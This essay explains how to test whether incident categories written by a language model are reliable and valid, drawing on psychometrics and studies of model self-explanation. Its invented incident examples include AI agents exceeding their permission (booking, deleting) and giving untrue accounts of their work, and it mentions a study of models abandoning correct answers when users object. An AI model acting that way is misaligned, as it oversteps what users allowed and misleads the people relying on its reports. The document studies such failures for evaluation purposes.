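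The researchers could see the underlying probabilities for only one model, text-davinci-003. It almost always gave the other correct continuations a higher probability than any incorrect one, even though it usually gave the same answer. When the researchers asked models to list every valid continuation, the best result covered only 41% of them. Number sequences are much simpler than incident reports, but the experiment suggests that the company should ask for alternative frameworks directly and shouldn't assume the list is complete.

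### From facts to frameworks

Semantic entropy is hard to apply to frameworks because it requires deciding whether two answers mean the same thing, and two frameworks can agree on most reports and differ on the rest. The method has trouble with partial overlap even for simple facts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1 October 1998 and sometimes just to 1998. The software counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same fault with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". The same problem would arise if one framework split another's category in two.

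The 2024 study suggests a solution, because it dealt with a similar problem in biographies. When GPT-4 rewrote a sentence about somebody, it might describe their family one time and their profession the next, even though it wasn't uncertain about either. The study therefore broke each biography into single claims, turned the claims into questions, and measured the entropy of the answers to each question.

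Frameworks can be compared by checking whether they put the same pairs of reports together. The company could collect ten frameworks from ten fresh sessions, sort the 100 reports with each, and count how often each pair shares a category. A pair that is together in all ten frameworks, or in none, doesn't depend on the session. A pair that is together in five is the least stable. The results might show, for example, that reports of agents lying about their work nearly always end up together, while the boundary between misreading an instruction and dropping a step changes every time. The company could then keep the False Report category and reconsider that boundary.

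A boundary between categories may be legitimate even if it changes from one framework to the next. The company could sort its incidents by what the agent did wrong, by how much harm resulted, or by which team has to fix the problem. The deleted calendar meetings and an unpaid invoice might share a category when sorted by harm but not when sorted by cause, so two good frameworks could have an adjusted Rand index near 0. The company can test whether this explains the variation by stating a purpose in its request, such as deciding what to change in the agent's instructions. If the ten frameworks become much more alike, most of the variation came from the open-ended request. If they still disagree, the model is more likely to be choosing its categories arbitrarily.

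Stability has a rival explanation too. The model wrote the company's framework without any reports, so if it writes the same one again, it may just be repeating a stock answer from its training text. To find out, the company could have some sessions build frameworks from the reports, giving each session a different random half, and have other sessions answer with no reports at all. It would then sort all 100 reports with every framework and calculate the average index for each kind of comparison. These figures are invented:

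| Frameworks compared | If the reports shaped the categories | If the model gave a stock answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two built from different halves of the reports | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One built from reports, one built without any | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The first row alone can't separate the two explanations. Even the pattern in the last column wouldn't prove that the model ignored the reports, because a stock answer can be correct if the company's incidents are typical.

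A more decisive test is to change the reports so that the stock answer no longer fits. The company could add 30 invented incidents of poor judgement, like the client lunch at a badly reviewed restaurant. A framework based on the new reports should have a category for them. If fresh sessions keep returning the original four categories, the model is probably not using the reports to choose them.

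## Checking whether consistent categories measure anything

Suppose the company's framework passes every test so far. Raters agree, they follow the definitions, and fresh sessions keep grouping the reports the same way. The categories could still be like star signs, which are reliable but not valid. To rule this out, the company has to compare the categories with something outside the framework, such as the agent's activity log or the repair that fixes each failure.

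Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem, because they try to measure things that nobody can observe directly, like anxiety and intelligence.

### How reliability limits validity

In the usual model of a test score, each score is a true value plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Random errors add variation to both of two measures, but they don't make the measures rise and fall together. The scores therefore correlate less strongly than the true values do:

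r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Measurement error lowers the correlation we observe between two tests, an effect psychologists call attenuation. If one test has a reliability of 0.64 and another has 0.81, the highest correlation we can expect between their scores is √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72, even if the things they measure are perfectly correlated. If the true correlation is 0.5, we would expect to observe a correlation of 0.36.

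Better reliability raises this ceiling, but if the true correlation is 0, the measured correlation is still expected to be 0. The formula holds only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both measures share a mistake, they can correlate even when the true values don't.

Something similar happens with categories. Suppose misreadings and dropped steps are equally common, and that rewording the user's instruction would repair 80% of real misreadings but only 20% of real dropped steps. With perfect sorting, the company would see a difference of 60 percentage points between the two repair rates. But the two runs in the earlier table had a kappa of only 0.33 when choosing between Misread Instruction and Lost Thread. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely in both directions, each run would have been right about 79% of the time.

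The reports that a run labels Misread Instruction would then be about 79% misreadings and 21% dropped steps, so rewording would repair 67% of them, compared with 33% of the reports labelled Lost Thread. The difference shrinks to about 34 points, which is roughly 60 × √0.33. The calculation is more complicated when there are more categories or when some kinds of mistake are more common than others, but random mistakes still tend to make the groups look more alike. Using the most common label from many runs reduces this problem but doesn't correct mistakes that every run makes.

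### Near-perfect agreement with almost no correlation

Scores can be almost perfectly reliable and still be far less valid than their reliability would allow. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used 857 submissions to the European Commission's 2020–21 consultation on regulating AI. Of these, 348 included both a free text and survey answers about safety, rights and explainability, which is roughly whether people can find out why an AI system did what it did. The model Qwen3.5-397b-A17b scored each text five times, from 0 to 5, for concern about each subject, and the researchers compared the scores with the same respondents' survey answers.

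The five runs produced nearly identical scores. Their intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between numerical scores and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.994 to 0.996. But the model's scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers (0.029 for safety, 0.176 for rights and 0.097 for explainability). For an individual respondent, the two measures could differ by about four points on the five-point range.

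Random error can't explain such low correlations. Even if the survey answers had a reliability of only 0.5, the ceiling would be about 0.71. For unreliable survey answers alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.176, their reliability would have to be about 0.03. (Agreement between runs may overstate the reliability of the model's scores, because a reworded prompt could change them. But if both reliabilities were 0.5, the ceiling would still be 0.5.)

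The wording of the questions is a more likely cause. The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety also expressed concern, so the model's scores barely separated mild from serious concern. The rights score also correlated almost as strongly with survey answers about explainability (0.162) as with answers about rights, so it may have measured general worry about AI.

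The gap between text and survey also varied by type of organisation. On a standardised scale, the 38 business associations scored 1.00 higher for concern in their texts than in their survey answers, while the 15 public authorities scored 0.70 lower. This may be because organisations adjust their writing for a public audience, but Batzdorfer and Santagiustina note that different writing conventions could produce the same pattern.

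They also don't treat the survey as the truth, since people's answers depend on how a question is worded and on what seems acceptable. The model's scores may be a good measure of how strongly an organisation stresses a subject in public. The study also covered only one model and one consultation. Still, a researcher couldn't have told from the agreement between the five runs that the scores were no substitute for the survey.

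The wording of the company's incident reports also depends on who wrote them. An employee who gave an agent a vague instruction might write that the agent "went too far" instead of admitting that the instruction was unclear. Raters would then agree on Overreach, and the category would partly reflect how employees describe their own mistakes.

### Why people agree about signs that don't work

Raters can also agree because they share a false belief. In 1967, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which clinicians infer personality traits from a patient's drawings of people. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% of the clinical psychologists in the study said unusual eyes in a drawing were a sign of suspiciousness, and 82% said a large or emphasised head was a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had contradicted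 these beliefs.

The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the man who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They had assigned the statements at random, so the statements had no real connection with the drawings. When asked which features went with which traits, the students reported the same links as the clinicians, including one between eyes and suspiciousness.

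In 1969, the Chapmans got a similar result with the Rorschach inkblot test. Most clinicians believed that certain responses, such as seeing women's clothing, were signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Students reported the same signs after studying material in which those responses had no correlation with homosexuality.

Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. People commonly associate wide eyes with wariness, and that seems to be enough for clinicians and students to reach the same wrong answer.

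Training may not stop people from seeing connections that aren't there. In 1976, Dowling and Graham paired the names of scales from a personality questionnaire with descriptions of behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible", so that no behaviour went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw a connection for six of the ten behaviours, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) used a similar design with handwriting samples and invented personality profiles, and Watts and colleagues count it among the replications.

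These experiments measured what people believed about signs, not how consistently they sorted cases. But if nine in ten clinicians believe that odd eyes indicate suspiciousness, most of them will probably put the same drawings in a "suspicious" category, and their kappa could be high.

Models learn from text that people wrote, including text that repeats these associations. Two models from different companies may therefore agree for the same reason that the students agreed with the clinicians. This is an argument by analogy, but the company can adapt the Chapmans' design to test its own raters:

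1. Take the 100 sorted reports and attach an invented cause to each one, drawn at random from "unclear instruction", "too many permissions" and "too many steps".
2. Check that no category has noticeably more of one cause than the others do.
3. Ask several models which categories go with which causes.

If the models all reply that Overreach goes with too many permissions, their replies reflect expectations and would sound equally convincing whether or not the connection existed. The company should therefore determine what its categories predict by counting.

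### Predictions that could fail

A test of anxiety has no perfect standard to compare it with, so Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argue that the evidence has to come from many predictions. They say a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe.

In their example, a test's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure how much students care about academic success. The anxiety explanation gains support because the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness (0.45) and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking (0.55). The scores have almost no relationship with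 social class or career aims, which is evidence against the other explanation because academic ambition should be related to both.

A framework a model has just invented has hardly any network, only some names and definitions. The company would have to add predictions that could turn out wrong. Cronbach and Meehl suggest comparing groups that should differ. For example, Overreach should be less common among agents that can only read files than among those that can change them. They also suggest intervening. If the company starts requiring approval for every purchase and deletion, Overreach should become less common and Lost Thread should not.

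The match doesn't have to be perfect, and a perfect match can be a bad sign. Churchgoers should on average score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes towards the church, but the two groups should overlap, because the scale is supposed to measure more than attendance. Similarly, if raters chose Overreach for every failure by an agent that can change files and for no others, the category would measure only the agent's permissions.

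The outside measure can also be cruder than the framework. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first judged temperature by touch. People came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it roughly matched what they felt, but its readings were more consistent than touch and fit better with other facts, such as melting points. Thermometers then replaced touch as the standard.

Many established measures haven't been through this process either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows whether many popular psychological measures are valid.

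### Measuring the same thing in different ways

Several successful predictions are weaker evidence if they all depend on the same source. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. By this standard, agreement among 30 runs of one model on the same reports is almost entirely evidence of reliability. Adding a second model or an employee as a rater moves the test a little towards validity, but all the raters still read the same text.

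A 1934 study by Kelley and Krey shows how relying on a single method can mislead. Schoolchildren rated one another on traits such as courtesy and honesty, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The courtesy ratings had a reliability of 0.82, but they correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. That measure's low reliability, 0.28, limited the possible correlation to about 0.48, but 0.13 is still far below that limit. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 with each other, so the children were probably recording something more general, such as how much they liked a classmate.

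Campbell and Fiske therefore require two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a weaker relationship with measures of other traits. They require discriminant evidence because anyone who proposes a new construct also claims that it differs from existing ones.

Tests of "social intelligence" failed on these grounds. In data that R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, tests of memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.33 on average, with different kinds of tests of general mental alertness. Although the name was plausible, the tests gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

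The company could use the agents' activity logs as its second method, since software records each action without knowing how an employee will describe it. One group of raters would read only the incident reports, and another would read only the original instructions and the logs. Both would answer separate yes-or-no questions about whether the agent exceeded its permission and whether it gave an untrue account. (The usual rule of one category per report would make the categories look more distinct than they are, because choosing one excludes the others.)

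The two groups' answers about permission should match fairly well, and better than either group's answers about permission match the other group's answers about untrue accounts. If they don't, raters may be using both categories for any incident that sounds serious.

### What the categories support and what causes them

A category that passes these tests still doesn't support every conclusion someone might draw from it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argues that validity is a property of how people interpret scores and the actions they base on them, not of the test itself. He counts any coding or summary of observed regularities as a score, which includes a monthly count of incident categories.

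Suppose the company counts 18 False Reports in a month. The priority rule puts some honest misunderstandings in this category, so the count could be a reason for employees to check what agents tell them, but it wouldn't show that agents lied 18 times. A manager who saw only the category name might withdraw an agent for dishonesty.

Messick identifies two main threats to validity, and this example has both. The first is leaving out part of the construct, as the same rule does when it excludes some misreadings from the count for Misread Instruction. The second is variation that is reliable but irrelevant, such as differences in how employees describe their mistakes.

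He also divides the evidence for validity into six aspects, and agreement between raters belongs to only one of them, generalisability. The others concern whether the content represents the subject, whether the expected processes produce the answers, whether the scoring fits the structure of the subject, whether scores relate to other measures as expected, and what happens when people use the scores. Together, the evidence should form an argument for one interpretation and against its plausible rivals.

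*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. For Overreach to be valid in this sense, some agents must exceed what users allow, and this must lead raters to choose the category.

The company could test the causal part by staging incidents in which an agent deletes the same old files in two copies of its system. The user's instruction would allow the deletion in only one copy. Employees who don't know the purpose of the test would write a report on each incident, and raters would sort the reports. If the raters choose Overreach equally often for both versions, they are responding to something other than permission, perhaps just the mention of a deletion.

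Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, compares the difference between these two approaches to the difference between a justified belief and a true one. Messick describes when people have good grounds for an interpretation, while Borsboom and colleagues describe when a test measures something, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

But Larroulet Philippi also argues that the causal definition is too vague to apply without knowing what the measurement is for. If every difference in the attribute has to change the result, and nothing else may affect it, then no intelligence test is valid, because a test with a limited number of questions can't register every difference. If it's enough for some differences to have an effect, almost anything further along the causal chain counts as a valid measure. For example, if overreach annoys employees and annoyed employees write longer reports,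 then report length would be a valid measure of overreach.

This objection seems right for the company's purposes. Its categories might be good enough to decide which instructions to reword but not whether a supplier broke its contract. The company needs to decide what it will use the framework for before it can test whether the framework is good enough.

### Choosing an outcome before sorting

The company kept Misread Instruction and Lost Thread separate because they might need different repairs. It can test this by rewording the instructions for both kinds of failure, which should mainly help after misreadings. To keep the outcome independent of the categories, it should settle the details before anyone sorts the reports:

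1. Write down the decision that depends on the distinction. Here, it is whether to reword an instruction after a failure.
2. Predict which category will do better and the smallest difference that would matter. The company might require rewording to repair at least 30 percentage points more of the Misread Instruction cases.
3. Choose an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the report. The agent could repeat each task in a copy of the company's systems, and software could check whether the final calendar, booking or email is correct.
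4. Include a comparison. Agents don't always fail twice, so the agent should also repeat each task with the original wording. A case counts as repaired only if the agent usually fails with the old wording and usually succeeds with the new one.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the framework reword all the instructions by the same rules. Otherwise, they may work harder on the cases they expect to repair.
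6. Keep the results from the raters, and keep the categories from whoever records the results.

The company then uses the most common answer from its model runs to sort each report. Suppose this gives 32 Misread Instruction cases and 22 Lost Thread cases. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Category | Reports | Repaired, first result | Repaired, second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread Instruction | 32 | 25 (78%) | 17 (53%) |
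| Lost Thread | 22 | 5 (23%) | 12 (55%) |

In the first result, misreadings and dropped steps differ by 55 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 33 to 78, so the company has good reason to reword instructions after misreadings and try something else for dropped steps.

In the second result, rewording works about equally well for both categories, so the distinction makes no difference to this repair. The interval runs from 28 points in favour of Lost Thread to 26 points in favour of Misread Instruction, so a moderate difference is still possible, but the 30-point advantage the company wanted is unlikely.

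The company has to look at all four groups of cases, the repaired and unrepaired ones in each category. Watts and colleagues explain that people tend to concentrate on cases where the two things they are looking for occur together, such as a full moon and a crime. In the second result, someone who never checked how often rewording repaired the dropped steps might see the 17 repaired misreadings as a success for the framework.

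The first result might also have occurred because Misread Instruction cases are easier to fix, whatever the company tries. A second repair can test this. Suppose the company gives the agent a checklist of steps, and this repairs six of the 32 Misread Instruction cases and 16 of the 22 Lost Thread cases. Each category then responds better to a different repair, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. If the checklist had also worked much better on Misread Instruction cases, difficulty would have been the more likely explanation.

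Running the same comparison with the deliberately empty frameworks also helps. The first-letter rule had a kappa of 0.99, but there is no reason for rewording to work better on reports that begin with a particular letter. If the four temperaments predict the repairs as well as the model's categories do, the company has little reason to prefer the model's categories for this purpose.

A prediction can fail, as in the second result, even if the categories are sound. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations. Here, the raters may not have separated misreadings from dropped steps, the company may be wrong that rewording mainly helps with misreadings, or the experiment may have been faulty, perhaps because the rewording was poor. If the company changes its theory, it needs to test the change on new reports, as it would for a change to its codebook.

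The distinction could also help predict another outcome, such as how long a failure takes to clean up. But the company can't keep testing outcomes until it finds a difference. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% significance level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the categories were unrelated to all of them.

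## What a failed test shows about the framework

Suppose the company's framework does badly. Raters disagree about many of the reports, and separate runs of the model that wrote the categories often give different answers. A natural conclusion is that the model made the categories up, which could mean either that it did no analysis before it wrote the list or that the categories mark no real difference among the incidents.

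### How the list came about and whether it is right

The company knows without a test that the model didn't derive its four categories from incident reports, because the model had none to analyse. The categories could still be right. Conversely, CLIMB analysed real cases and still produced two categories for the same network failures.

A sorting test doesn't measure how a codebook was made, because its result depends only on the codebook, the cases and the raters. If a model wrote a codebook in a few seconds and a researcher arrived at the same text after reading 10,000 reports, both codebooks would get the same score. A low score is at most indirect evidence that nobody did the analysis, since careful analysis probably tends to produce categories that are easier to apply.

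An exception is when a model makes a checkable claim about its own work. Suppose the model had received the 100 reports and stated that 32 were misreadings. If counts from fresh sessions with the same codebook range from 15 to 50, the company should doubt that the model counted carefully.

Changing the input, as in the test with added incidents of poor judgement, is a better way to study how the model chose its categories than asking it. The company could also ask, but research on people's accounts of their own reasons suggests treating the answer with caution.

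### People's accounts of their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explain their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people in this situation judge what would be a plausible reason rather than remember how they decided, and the knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason than its place on a table.

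Plausible reasons are sometimes correct. In another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application and judged the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. For intelligence, the women's reports of how much each detail had influenced them correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. For the other three judgements, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. Observers who saw only a summary of the details gave almost the same answers as the women, and did just as well on intelligence (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report isn't evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's.

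People can pass that stricter test in some situations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, then reported how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. Their reports had an average correlation with the weights that best explained their choices of at least 0.80 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Observers who saw all the choices and could earn money for accuracy did worse. Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

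The difference may be that people readily think of a home's attributes as reasons for choosing it, whereas few would think of a stocking's position. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that their studies don't show people can never report accurately.

For the company, this means that a model's invented account of how it made a framework doesn't show whether the framework is good. The people choosing stockings were wrong about their reasons and about the stockings, which were identical. But the women judging intelligence gave correct answers about what had influenced them, even though, if Nisbett and Wilson are right, they were also relying on what seemed plausible. A model could likewise invent an account of how it arrived at four good categories.

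### Whether a model's stated criteria predict its answers

According to *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model's account of its own behaviour is meaningful only if it predicts that behaviour. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. They tested 12 model set-ups on nine evaluations, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. When the models were given only a description of each situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The models' predictions seemed to reflect some general information about how AI systems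 behave, but little that was specific to the model making them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a better result on a task closer to sorting. They had 18 models answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted that model's answer in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations reduced the predictors' error rate by 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the model's answer wrong.

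Training can also make such reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly generated preferences. The researchers never gave the models these preferences as numbers, but the preference weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. Training the models to report weights raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Without the training on choices, the models did little better than chance at guessing these weights, so general knowledge can't explain the result.

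The company can adapt Mayne and colleagues' method to its codebook. A second model would see a few of the original model's answers and predict its categories for new reports, once with the codebook and once without. If the codebook doesn't improve the predictions, it probably doesn't describe how the original model sorts reports. The original model may still be sorting by a real difference that it didn't write down. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found something similar with human predictors, who benefited most from explanations that stated a criterion the model also applied.

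Asking the model to explain its mistakes is less useful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations of its errors and was the least accurate of six models.

### Real categories without a sharp rule

Some real categories are hard to define. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein finds no feature that board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games all share, only overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblance. Yet people use the word "game" every day without much trouble. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson report that most natural concepts seem to have typical features rather than defining ones.

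A codebook with strict rules for inclusion and exclusion may do badly on a good category if the category's members share only a family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis argue that the most typical members of a category have the least in common with neighbouring categories, and Hampton adds that people agree about the centre of a category but may disagree about its boundary. If Overreach is a category of this kind, raters should agree about typical cases, such as an agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for prices, and disagree mainly about doubtful ones. If they disagree just as often about reports that they consider typical, family resemblance doesn't explain the failure.

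Each rater may also apply a category consistently but draw its boundary in a different place from other raters. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had students sort lists of items, many of them borderline, into everyday categories and repeat the task a month later. The students agreed with their own earlier answers considerably more than they agreed with one another. High agreement within each model and low agreement between models could have the same cause.

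Experts can also draw a distinction but describe it badly. Nisbett and Wilson discuss Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to each piece of information. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated weights and those implied by the experts' judgements, although almost all found some correspondence. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which people's descriptions of their rules were much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

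*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) found an extreme version of this in a model. The experiment trained GPT-3 to sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether a string contained a digit. GPT-3 learned ten kinds of rule with over 90% accuracy, even on inputs designed to confuse it, but stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. GPT-4, which learned from examples in its instructions, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time for the three kinds it sorted best. Both models are now very old, but the experiment shows that a model can sort very accurately by a rule it states poorly.

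A more recent study, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can pass criteria to one another. One model labelled texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and tried to write the instructions that had produced the labels. The first model then applied those instructions to new texts, and the researchers compared the results with its original labels. They did this for 1,270 criteria with 14 models of different sizes and projected how the match would improve in more capable models.

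For 65 criteria, the projected match levelled off below the researchers' threshold. Many of these criteria depended on identity or social groups, such as a writer's comic voice. The models labelled texts by these criteria as reliably as by the others, so inconsistent labelling doesn't explain the result. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of those 37. For example, trained coders marked parody in television scenes with an alpha of 0.82. These studies used their own materials and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one kind of rater can use a criterion that another can't.

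### Other explanations for a failure

Besides confabulated structure, at least five things can cause a low score. Each tends to leave a different pattern:

| Explanation | Pattern in the results | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A real distinction, badly worded | Disagreements cluster between two categories, and raters read the same rule differently | Rewrite that rule only, then sort new cases with the old and new versions |
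| Overlapping categories | Raters agree about what happened but choose different categories | Ask a separate yes-or-no question for each category and count the cases that get two yeses |
| Cases that lack the needed information | Disagreements cluster in short or vague reports | Add the missing facts, then sort the same cases with and without them |
| A weak rater | One rater makes mistakes on clear cases, even with an established codebook | Use a stronger model or trained people |
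| Unstable settings | Answers in many categories change with the wording, the order of the categories or the model version | Fix all the settings, then change one at a time |
| No real difference | Disagreement continues after these repairs, even on supposedly typical cases | Compare with deliberately empty frameworks and with an outcome chosen in advance |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and the patterns are only clues. For example, a weak rater might handle three categories well and fail on the fourth.

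Overlap can be hard to recognise because raters seem to disagree more than they do. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models which of two responses was better, and also had them compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. Even when two models preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The models also weighted the attributes differently. Similarly, two raters might agree that an agent misread an instruction and exceeded its permission, but disagree about which matters more. A rule about which failure takes priority would help them, but clearer definitions would not.

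The 85.9% figure excludes two models whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, and any comparison where a model's answer changed with the order. Agreement was also much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). The company therefore shouldn't assume that its raters agree about the facts before asking them.

It is easier to test whether unstable settings caused a failure. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had models make predictions, such as whether a person's income was above $50,000, and then edit the person's details to change the prediction. On the income task, 97% of the edits worked when the models could change as much as they liked, but only 36% worked when they had to make the smallest possible change. The models could find a clear case on the other side of the boundary but usually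 couldn't locate the boundary itself. To check whether a shifting boundary had caused the failures, the researchers repeated one model's predictions with 50 versions of the instructions. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed with all 50 versions, so unstable predictions couldn't explain most of the failures.

Reducing the randomness in a model's answers is not a good substitute for this check. If a model has a 51% chance of choosing Misread Instruction for a report and a 49% chance of choosing Lost Thread, making it always give the more likely answer will produce perfect agreement between runs, but the report will be just as ambiguous as before.

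### Misread Instruction and Lost Thread

In the constructed example, both runs put the same 52 reports in either Misread Instruction or Lost Thread. They agreed on 35 and disagreed on 17, for a kappa of only 0.33. The results below, also invented, show how the company could work through the table.

Unstable settings probably didn't cause the failure, because the model separated Overreach from False Report well in the same runs, with a kappa of 0.81. The model may be a weak rater on this distinction alone. But if the two employees also disagree on 15 of the 50 reports that they both put in one of these categories, their disagreement rate is about the same as the model's, so a stronger rater probably won't solve the problem.

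The company next asks two separate questions about each of the 17 disputed reports. Did the agent take a word or phrase in the wrong sense? Did it leave unfinished a step that it had taken to be part of the task? The answers divide the reports into three groups:

- In three reports, the answer to both questions is yes, and the report doesn't show which failure happened first. These are overlapping cases that the priority rule can't settle.
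- In three others, raters understand "step" differently. For example, an agent listed "invite the six directors" and invited five. One rater treats this as a single unfinished step, which makes it Lost Thread. Another treats the sixth invitation as a step that the agent never listed, which makes it Misread Instruction. The codebook needs a definition of "step".
- In the remaining 11, nobody can answer the second question. The report might state that the agent booked a room and invited nobody, but not whether invitations were ever in its plan. The runs could have chosen "cannot judge" but never did, so they were probably guessing.

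Missing information therefore looks like the main cause. To test this, the company adds the agent's plan and activity log to all 52 reports, then has two new runs choose between the two categories. Two other runs sort the same reports without the logs:

| Version of the reports | Same category in both runs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Without logs | 35 of 52 | 0.33 |
| With logs | 46 of 52 | 0.76 |

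The company has to include all 52 reports, not only the 17 disputed ones. If raters were guessing about those 17, some of their guesses would match the second time by luck, and agreement would seem to improve even if the logs were useless.

Given this result, the company should keep both categories, define "step", and add a line to its report form for what the agent had planned to do. The first kappa was not evidence that the distinction was baseless. The model still invented the distinction without reading any reports, so the result also shows that a guess can be usable.

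If agreement had stayed at 35 even with the logs and a better definition, the company would have had a stronger reason to doubt the distinction. It could then check how well the repairs worked. If rewording the instruction still worked much better for the cases that most runs called Misread Instruction, the raters would be detecting a real difference, though not precisely enough to classify every report. If rewording worked equally well for both categories, merging them would make more sense.

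### How much a failure should change the company's mind

A failed test is evidence that a framework's structure is confabulated only if confabulated frameworks fail more often than sound ones. "Confabulated" here describes only the framework itself, not how the model produced it.

Imagine 200 frameworks, half of them confabulated and half sound. Suppose 60% of the confabulated ones fail a sorting test, as do 30% of the sound ones. The 90 failures then include 60 confabulated frameworks, so the probability that a failed framework is confabulated is 60/90, or 0.67. The 110 frameworks that pass include 40 confabulated ones, so the probability after a pass is 40/110, or 0.36. This is Bayes' rule:

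P(confabulated | fail) = P(fail | confabulated) × P(confabulated) / P(fail)

Both results move the company away from its starting point of 0.50, but neither settles the question. Now suppose the company first repairs the wording and the cases. Sound frameworks benefit most, because those were the problems holding them back, and their failure rate drops to 10%. The rate for confabulated ones drops only to 50%:

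| Test | Confabulated frameworks that fail | Sound frameworks that fail | Probability of confabulation after a failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 60% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| After repairs | 50% | 10% | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The repairs make a failure much more informative but hardly change what a pass means. Clearer wording also helps some confabulated frameworks pass, since raters can apply almost any rule if it is clear enough.

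If a framework fails both before and after the repairs, the company shouldn't treat the two failures as independent evidence. Doing so would give a probability of 0.91, which is probably too high because both tests use the same categories and perhaps the same raters.

What a failure shows also depends on how likely confabulation was before the test. If only one framework in five is confabulated, a failure before the repairs raises the probability of confabulation to 0.33, and a failure after them raises it to 0.56. A company with good reason to trust a framework, perhaps because its categories resemble ones that specialists already use, should need more than one failed test to abandon it.

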